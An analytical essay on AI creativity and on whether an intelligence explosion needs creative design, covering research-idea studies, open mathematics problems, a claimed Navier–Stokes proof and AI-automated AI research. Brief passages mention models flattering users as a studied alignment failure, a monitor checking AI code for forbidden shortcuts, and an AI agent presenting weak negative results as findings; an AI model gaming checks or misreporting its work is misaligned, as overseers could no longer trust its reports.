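If a model gives everyone the same clever answer, it is less useful as a source of ideas than that answer alone would suggest. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, most of them based on what users had typed. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

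The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will be fairly similar because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, they found that 20 to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the Hivemind study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, and those might also be similar to one another.

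Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor request with 15 other models. The river appeared in 604 of 750 answers, or about 81%, and the weaver in 14%. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the instructions alone produced more varied answers.

A metaphor is a clear case of combinational creativity, but "time is a river" is an ancient combination that every model has read many times, so most of these answers contain nothing new. Models produce other metaphors when given better instructions, so the repetition seems to come mostly from their default tendencies rather than a lack of ability. The pure analyst, by contrast, couldn't produce a less obvious metaphor under any instructions.

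### Research ideas

Research proposals come closer to the kind of invention that matters for superintelligence. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues compared ideas from human experts with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven topics in language technology. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system looked up earlier papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from judged the AI's ideas significantly more novel.

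A proposal can look original and still not work. So Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and was assigned an idea within it. They spent an average of about 100 hours on the work and wrote up the results in a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from a human or an AI.

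| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four measures, which erased the AI's lead. People's ideas ended up slightly ahead, but with only 43 ideas this difference could be due to chance. Treating all 181 reviews as separate results makes the human lead significant on most measures, though not on novelty, but this overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

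The tournament may partly explain the fall. Picking the best-looking of thousands of ideas tends to favour ideas whose flaws are hard to see, and if the reviewers missed the same flaws, they would have scored the proposals too highly. Scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated, so the experts weren't very good at predicting results. Producing thousands of ideas is therefore of limited use without a judge who can tell which ones will work.

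Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) tested nine newer settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, gave a model the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and asked it for a new idea. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas by type.

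| Share of ideas | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Based mainly on a method that merges existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Connecting separate lines of work is combinational creativity, which the models have and, if anything, rely on too much. People more often looked for a missing explanation, for example, or a better way to measure something. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasons for doing the research came closest to the human mix, but over a third of its ideas would still have to change type to match it.

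The individual ideas were often respectable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3 for identifying a specific obstacle and people scored 2.56, though these scores also came from a model.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the study worked. The study prompted the models to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages them to connect the papers. The human ideas also came from thousands of research teams, and one researcher answering the same request 11,683 times would repeat themselves too. But some of the models may have been trained on some of the human papers, which should have made their ideas more like people's. So the difference is probably real but smaller than the percentages suggest.

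### Set problems and open problems

Mathematics allows a sharper comparison, because a proof either works or doesn't. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4, the hardest level, when that level was released in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* discloses that OpenAI funded the creation of the original problems.

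The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems know the answers, so Epoch AI also set a harder test, introduced on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 unsolved problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%.

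It would be easy to read the fall from 97.6% to 3% as the difference between analysis and creativity. But the open problems are harder in any case:

- Mathematicians had already tried to solve them and failed.
- Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty.
- AI systems had solved several other Erdős problems earlier, so the easiest ones for AI were already gone.
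- Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

No mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems when Epoch AI chose them. People and AI systems have since solved 17, according to Epoch AI's count, which includes solutions found without AI.

Separating analysis from creativity would require two sets of problems that people find equally hard, one that requires new concepts and one that requires only long searches. Nobody knows how to sort open problems this way before solving them. For example, a search program solved the mutilated chessboard problem in five seconds, although the problem seems to need a clever idea.

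AI systems have also solved open problems outside that test. Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems* quotes Epoch's announcement of one such solution, to a conjecture from a 2019 paper by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson. They had failed to prove it then and in several later attempts. Brian had placed the problem in the benchmark's "moderately interesting" category.

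According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI later had Astra try a larger batch of open problems, and it solved ten. Once people knew which ten, they found that older models could solve at least some of them too. The post concludes that the barrier is often "as simple as asking the right question", and in these cases a person asked it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raises the related worry that it is hard to know how significant unsolved problems are, or how hard anyone had tried to solve them.

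### The Navier–Stokes claim

That worry doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The question is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and people had solved only one of the others.

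OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an unreleased system had proved that a flow can break down. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes the construction, in which a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches along its axis, and its core gets smaller and faster while the total energy stays finite. The official prize rules allow such a force, but the result wouldn't show whether a fluid can break down without one, which many people would regard as the more natural question.

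IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 copies of the model first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Roughly 10,000 copies then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, sending one another 2.7 million messages. They wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 13 million each, which is about as much text as a hundred books. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, this would have cost $1.3 million, more than 4,000 times what Epoch allowed for each Erdős problem. Astra's 3% may therefore reflect the budget as much as the model.

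Another AI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. A Lean check is strong evidence that the steps are valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question. According to IBTimes Australia, independent mathematicians had not verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it when OpenAI made the announcement. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) presented the matter as settled. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, was far more sceptical, though OpenAI's page of the same date links to both a written proof and the Lean version.

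People also disagreed about credit. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a major problem. Their result was about the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI has acknowledged that they reached it first. The rumour didn't contain a proof, but OpenAI may have learned from it where to look. OpenAI also had its system try several of the other prize problems, and it announced a solution to only one.

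If the proof holds up, it is exploratory creativity of a very high order. The question, the equations and the rules of proof were fixed in advance, but experts had searched for decades without finding the answer. Whether it is also transformational depends on the proof's method. A vortex that tightens as it stretches is a familiar idea in fluid dynamics, but the method for controlling it might include a new concept that mathematicians will use elsewhere, or it might be a very long calculation with known tools.

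### Manuscripts and an enzyme

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

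Genewein and colleagues list other claims, including "candidate refutations" of the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. If a refutation is confirmed, the gap in difficulty between finding answers to hard problems and checking them may be somewhat smaller than most experts believed. As with the Navier–Stokes problem, people had already asked this question.

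The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of new ideas. One researcher can apply the same method to fifty similar questions and publish fifty correct papers, and a machine can do the same much faster. Lean can't identify the original work, since it checks only whether a proof is correct.

The evidence from biology is harder to interpret because the work involves more people. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, a set of proteins that carry out a chemical process in living things. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had already identified the system as worth studying, and at least part of the discovery was theirs. Claude may still have contributed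 something they had missed, but showing this would require a record of what the group knew before it consulted the model.

### Tests with a cut-off date

Hassabis's proposal to train a model only on what people knew around 1911 is meant to avoid this sort of dispute, because people agree that general relativity needed a new concept and already know what theory the model should arrive at.

It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the test. A scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1960, and one wrong date in a library catalogue could let in a whole modern textbook. The people who run the test can also give away the answer, for example by asking the model whether gravity might be a curvature of space, which is the concept it was supposed to find. There is also far less text from before 1911 than from today, so a model that failed might have done so only because it had too little training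 data.

A model can't have learned the answer to a problem from its training data if nobody had solved the problem when the data was collected. According to Epoch AI, the latest published training cut-off among the models it has tested on the Erdős problems is June 2026, before any of the solutions. So Astra can't have learned its two solutions from published ones.

Subtler leaks are still possible. After OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, anyone who gave the same problems to an older model already knew that an AI could solve them. Knowing this saves a lot of searching for solvable problems, even without any knowledge of the solutions. The rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster may have helped OpenAI in the same way.

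Unsolved problems are therefore better than a historical test for ruling out memory, but worse for finding out whether a system can form new concepts. A model would have to form a new concept to rediscover general relativity from 1911 texts, but it may be able to settle an Erdős problem by applying known methods for long enough.

### What people supplied

People chose the problems in all of these cases, and Roitblat would say that choosing them, along with the tests of success, was the hard part. But that doesn't explain how the systems solved the problems. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture about a century after Henri Poincaré posed it, and nobody calls his proof uncreative because someone else had asked the question. If the AI proofs are correct, they shouldn't be called uncreative for that reason either.

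These successes don't show that the systems can find good problems. OpenAI chose questions that mathematicians already considered important, and in the Navier–Stokes case it also had a rumour to guide it. Models had more freedom to decide what was worth doing in the research-idea studies, and there they often proposed connecting existing work.

How success is tested explains more of the difference. With a proof checker, a system can be fairly sure that the results it keeps are correct. Si and colleagues' system had only a ranker that judged how promising each idea looked, and its ideas lost their lead when people carried them out. This fits the view that creating is a kind of searching and judging, since the results were better where the judging was better. But Si and colleagues' system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about two years older than the systems that produced the proofs, so part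 of the difference may just be that the models improved.

On the evidence so far, current systems clearly have exploratory creativity. Even without the Navier–Stokes proof, they have settled questions that specialists had tried and failed to settle. They also have combinational creativity, though they tend to repeat themselves and to combine ideas that are already closely related. They are therefore already more than pure analysts in the narrow sense.

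Transformational creativity remains unproven, but the new proofs make it easier to apply McCarthy's test, because a proof in Lean has to state every definition it uses. The test was whether a solution needs concepts from outside the problem and the usual knowledge about it. Mathematicians could check which definitions in the 722 manuscripts nobody had used before, and whether the proofs become much longer without them. If a new definition made a hard problem much easier to solve, as colour does for the chessboard problem, that would be good evidence that the system can do something the pure analyst can't.

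## Whether an intelligence explosion needs creative design

Good's argument begins with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it doesn't apply to a purely analytical machine. But an intelligence explosion might not require all of those abilities. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, and much of that work looks more like analysis than invention. If such work were enough to make AI improve faster and faster, a machine that never had a new idea could still far surpass people.

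### An explosion without general intelligence

*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) restates Good's argument with three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on a *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

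Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers. The 49th generation will be over 100 times as intelligent as the humans who designed the first. But Chalmers admits that returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then one of 2.5%. In that case the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than those humans.

Chalmers then drops the assumption that intelligence is a single thing. An explosion needs only some capacity, which he calls G, for which three things are true:

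1. People can build a system that has more of G than they do.
2. In the systems that follow, more G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G.
3. Enough G brings any given level of some other capacity, H, that people care about.

If so, G and H will explode together unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of motivation prevents it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of G and some specific kind of reasoning as an example of H.

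On this version of the argument, a savant could start an explosion. Even a system far below human level overall could start one if it could improve itself, though Chalmers says it isn't obvious that such systems exist. If people deliberately limited an AI to answering questions and carrying out tasks, with no goals of its own, he thinks any explosion involving it would be "correspondingly limited".

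### Analysis as the capacity that amplifies itself

Analytical ability easily meets the first condition, because people have already built machines that calculate and check proofs better than humans can. The second condition is harder to meet, because a machine that is better at analysis would also have to be better at building analytical machines.

On the wide reading, the pure analyst could do a good deal of AI engineering. It could adjust the settings of a training run, rewrite code to run faster, or work out which documents a model learns most from. It would also have an evaluator, since anyone can score a new model on problems with known answers. Work of this sort may account for much of the progress so far. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so that reaching a given level of performance takes a third as much computing as it did the year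 before. They attribute this largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

But a small change can still require a new idea, and many recent ones improve the transformer. An analyst that could only vary the network designs of 2015 might have tuned them very well without ever arriving at the transformer.

Tuning also has limits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which can be made at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help with some parts of AI development more than others, producing "growth spurts" that stall when the other parts hold up progress.

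The same problem affects what Chalmers calls a *speed explosion*. If designers running on computers double their processing speed every two years of their own time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. A pure analyst might handle much of this work, because speeding up a known type of processor is mostly routine design, but those improvements can run out, as they did when vacuum tubes stopped shrinking and somebody had to invent the transistor.

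A purely analytical system can't invent, but it might be able to build a system that can. Chalmers points out that a capacity G needn't bring another capacity H, as long as it brings the ability to build systems that have H. The analytical system might find a training method that produces an inventive machine, much as natural selection produced inventive animals, and that machine could then take over the designing.

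If so, the *first* machine in an explosion might not need creative ability, even if a later one does. People would have to give the analyst a space of designs that included an inventive machine, and a test for identifying one. The test may be harder to provide. Random nouns can score highly on the word-list test, so a search that relied on it could easily select a machine that merely picked words at random.

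### How much the creative part slows research

Now suppose that people keep the creative part of AI research and hand everything else to a pure analyst. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for cases like this, where only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

- *p* is the share of the work that is analysis.
- *s* is how many times faster the analysis becomes.

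If analysis is 80% of the work and becomes 100 times faster, research goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.008) = 4.8 times as fast.

| Share of research that is analysis | Speed-up if analysis is 100 times faster | Speed-up if analysis takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

If analysis made up 80% of the work and an AI did it a hundred times faster, a ten-month project would take a little over two months, and people's creative work would fill 96% of that time. AI research would go 4.8 times as fast, which would be a huge change, but a one-time one. Making the AI's analysis another hundred times faster would raise the overall speedup only to just under 5.

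Anthropic has met a bottleneck of this kind. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. Reviewing code is analysis even on the narrow reading, so a good enough analyst would remove this bottleneck, but the next one might or might not require creative design.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the future Anthropic thinks it is heading for, in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This arrangement is close to people working with a pure analyst. By the formula, a hundredfold gain would need analysis to be at least 99% of the work, unless the creative part also got faster.

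The calculation assumes that each project needs as much creative work as before. But if analysis takes fewer resources, it could replace some of that work. Say an experienced researcher's ideas work one time in five, while simple variations on known methods work one time in 500. Normally it is more efficient to test the researcher's ideas. But if each test takes a hundredth of the resources, 500 tests take no more than five did before, and the researcher's talent for picking ideas is much less useful.

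Testing many variations this way can't help when the answer needs a concept from outside the space being searched. In AI research it also requires computing, because most tests involve training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. A machine that thinks 100 times faster still has to wait for those experiments. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but the results were inconclusive.

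### Ideas that get harder to find

The creative share might also grow, as researchers use up the easy ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) compared progress in several industries with research effort. It found that keeping chip density doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Steady progress in other fields, such as agriculture, also required more and more research.

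François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had made a broader case against an intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that science already improves itself, because scientists make tools that help them do more science, yet its progress looks roughly steady despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He also thought that most of people's problem-solving ability comes from their culture and tools, so a brain can do little alone, and a lone machine would be no more able than a lone genius to design its successor.

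A machine needn't work alone, however. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that people can copy an AI onto new hardware and edit it directly, which they can't do with a brain. Thousands of copies with access to human libraries and laboratories would have much of what Chollet says a single mind lacks. If the copies could only analyze, though, they would still depend on others for new concepts.

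Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on assumptions about growth that they haven't adequately supported. His reasons include Bloom's finding and the risk of bottlenecks. He addresses the claim that machines' *general* intelligence will accelerate through self-improvement. An explosion confined to programming ability would fall outside that claim, but the same doubts about growth apply to it.

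Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replied that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Turing helped to give the world the computer while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is a reasonable point about design in general, but it doesn't support an explosion driven by analysis alone. Turing came up with the concept of a universal machine, and didn't just calculate faster than other people. If small differences matter most when they lead to new concepts, the proportionality thesis is less plausible for analysis than for creative ability.

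Genewein and colleagues describe progress as a race between what AI adds to research and the rising effort that research requires. They agree with Thorstad that expecting growth rates to keep rising is a strong assumption, and note that growth in finite systems usually levels off in an S-curve. But AI has only just begun to automate its own research, and they don't think anyone knows where growth would start to level off.

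Cunningham and colleagues' model makes it easier to see what Bloom's finding does and doesn't rule out. They ask how many more discoveries researchers make each year when algorithms improve by 1%, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing fixed. If the answer is less than 1% more, growth slows down. If it is over 1%, growth speeds up by itself. Better algorithms affect the number of discoveries in two ways:

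- They change how easy the next discovery is. In the industries Bloom studied, this effect alone is well below 1%.
- They make AI more capable, and the AI then helps with the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this the *core feedback loop*.

The two effects add together. If the first is 0.4% and the second is 0.5%, the total is 0.9% and growth fades. If the second rises to 0.7%, the total is 1.1% and growth accelerates. An explosion can therefore happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the AI's contribution grows enough to compensate. The industries Bloom studied had hardly any of the second effect, because products such as tractors don't do research on how to improve themselves. Their history is a good reason to doubt that an explosion will happen, but it doesn't rule one out.

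The speed of AI research alone doesn't show whether the research is amplifying itself. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can go very fast without amplifying itself, and can start to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate. An AI with only analytical ability that made every researcher five times as productive might produce a few years of dramatic progress without an intelligence explosion.

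### AI research with a score to improve

AI does best at AI research when there is a number to improve. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. By its own measurements, the speed-up they achieve has risen from about 3 times to 52 times. This is an impressive result, and it counts as analysis on the wide reading because running time serves as the evaluator. But the task covers only one program and leaves out deciding what to train, so the result doesn't mean that AI research goes 52 times faster.

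AI systems have also become good at rerunning other people's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic says public benchmarks like this can't show how much AI speeds up its own development.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something closer to research. Two of the three work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, so this too is partly a laboratory's test of its own product. They chose ten *alignment failures*, which are ways in which models misbehave, such as telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

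1. Each copy read a survey of earlier research and the results so far.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote it up.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.
4. The copy trained a small model for about half an hour.
5. A separate evaluator scored the model, and the copy tried again.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

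The people had no chance to test or revise their ideas, while the AI's figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The result shows that testing many ideas can make up for a lack of good first ones, especially when the AI costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, but it doesn't show that Claude has better ideas than experts. Luck can't explain all of the improvement, because on every failure the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the AI had never seen.

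The AI didn't need to be very inventive. In the work on flattery, 98% of its methods used the same basic approach, which came from existing research. Neither starting a run from a human idea nor exploring a wider range of methods led to better scores. Chen and colleagues also made some copies of the AI keep only methods that an AI judge considered novel. On two failures, the judge's novelty scores for the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 and from 42 to 66, above the human ideas' scores of 36 and 41. In a separate behavioural test, the novel method did much better than the usual one on one failure and worse on the other.

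In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test of good behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model can evidently do useful work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was improving the stronger model's behaviour, not its ability to do research, so the experiment didn't create the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion needs.

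### AI research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested an AI model on research tasks that had no score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed what the model wrote.

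The AI did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. A second AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

The detailed scores make these results less clear evidence that research needs creativity than they first appear to be. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, at least as high as their scores for quality, clarity or significance. The AI had proposed directions much like the authors' own. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of its main budget unspent.

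Most of these are failures of judgement. A pure analyst wouldn't have mistaken a weak experiment for a strong one. But one does look like a failure of creativity. The AI asked for dozens of reviews of its drafts, and none recommended acceptance. It responded by adding caveats when the study needed a new design. An analyst could have seen that the design was bad without being able to come up with a better one.

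The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Companies have also released stronger models since. Even so, the model in the study improved steadily on the scored tasks, where it had an evaluator, and got stuck without one, which fits the view that creating is a kind of searching and judging.

### How fast the whole process is going

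Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, reports no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest stayed the same, research would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the true figure could be higher.

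Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to accelerating by itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and calculated that each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and probably did little to speed up engineers' work. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

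4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% a point. To reach the threshold, they would have needed to become about nine times as productive, since 1.15^16 is roughly 9.4.

The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from people's impressions of their own productivity, so the true number may be further below the threshold. On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period when models were improving quickly, and the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic says that AI can't yet design its own successor unaided, and that this ability isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

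AI may also be getting better at choosing what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. Researchers often call this skill "taste" and treat it as creative. If it mostly consists of choosing between existing options, a pure analyst could have it too, and the creative share of research is smaller than it seems.

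Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in all tasks. AI could then improve very quickly at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at making major breakthroughs. They add that, while trying to raise a score, such a system might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which could extend the progress to other fields. A purely analytical system could find that method only if it was already in the space that people had given the system to search.
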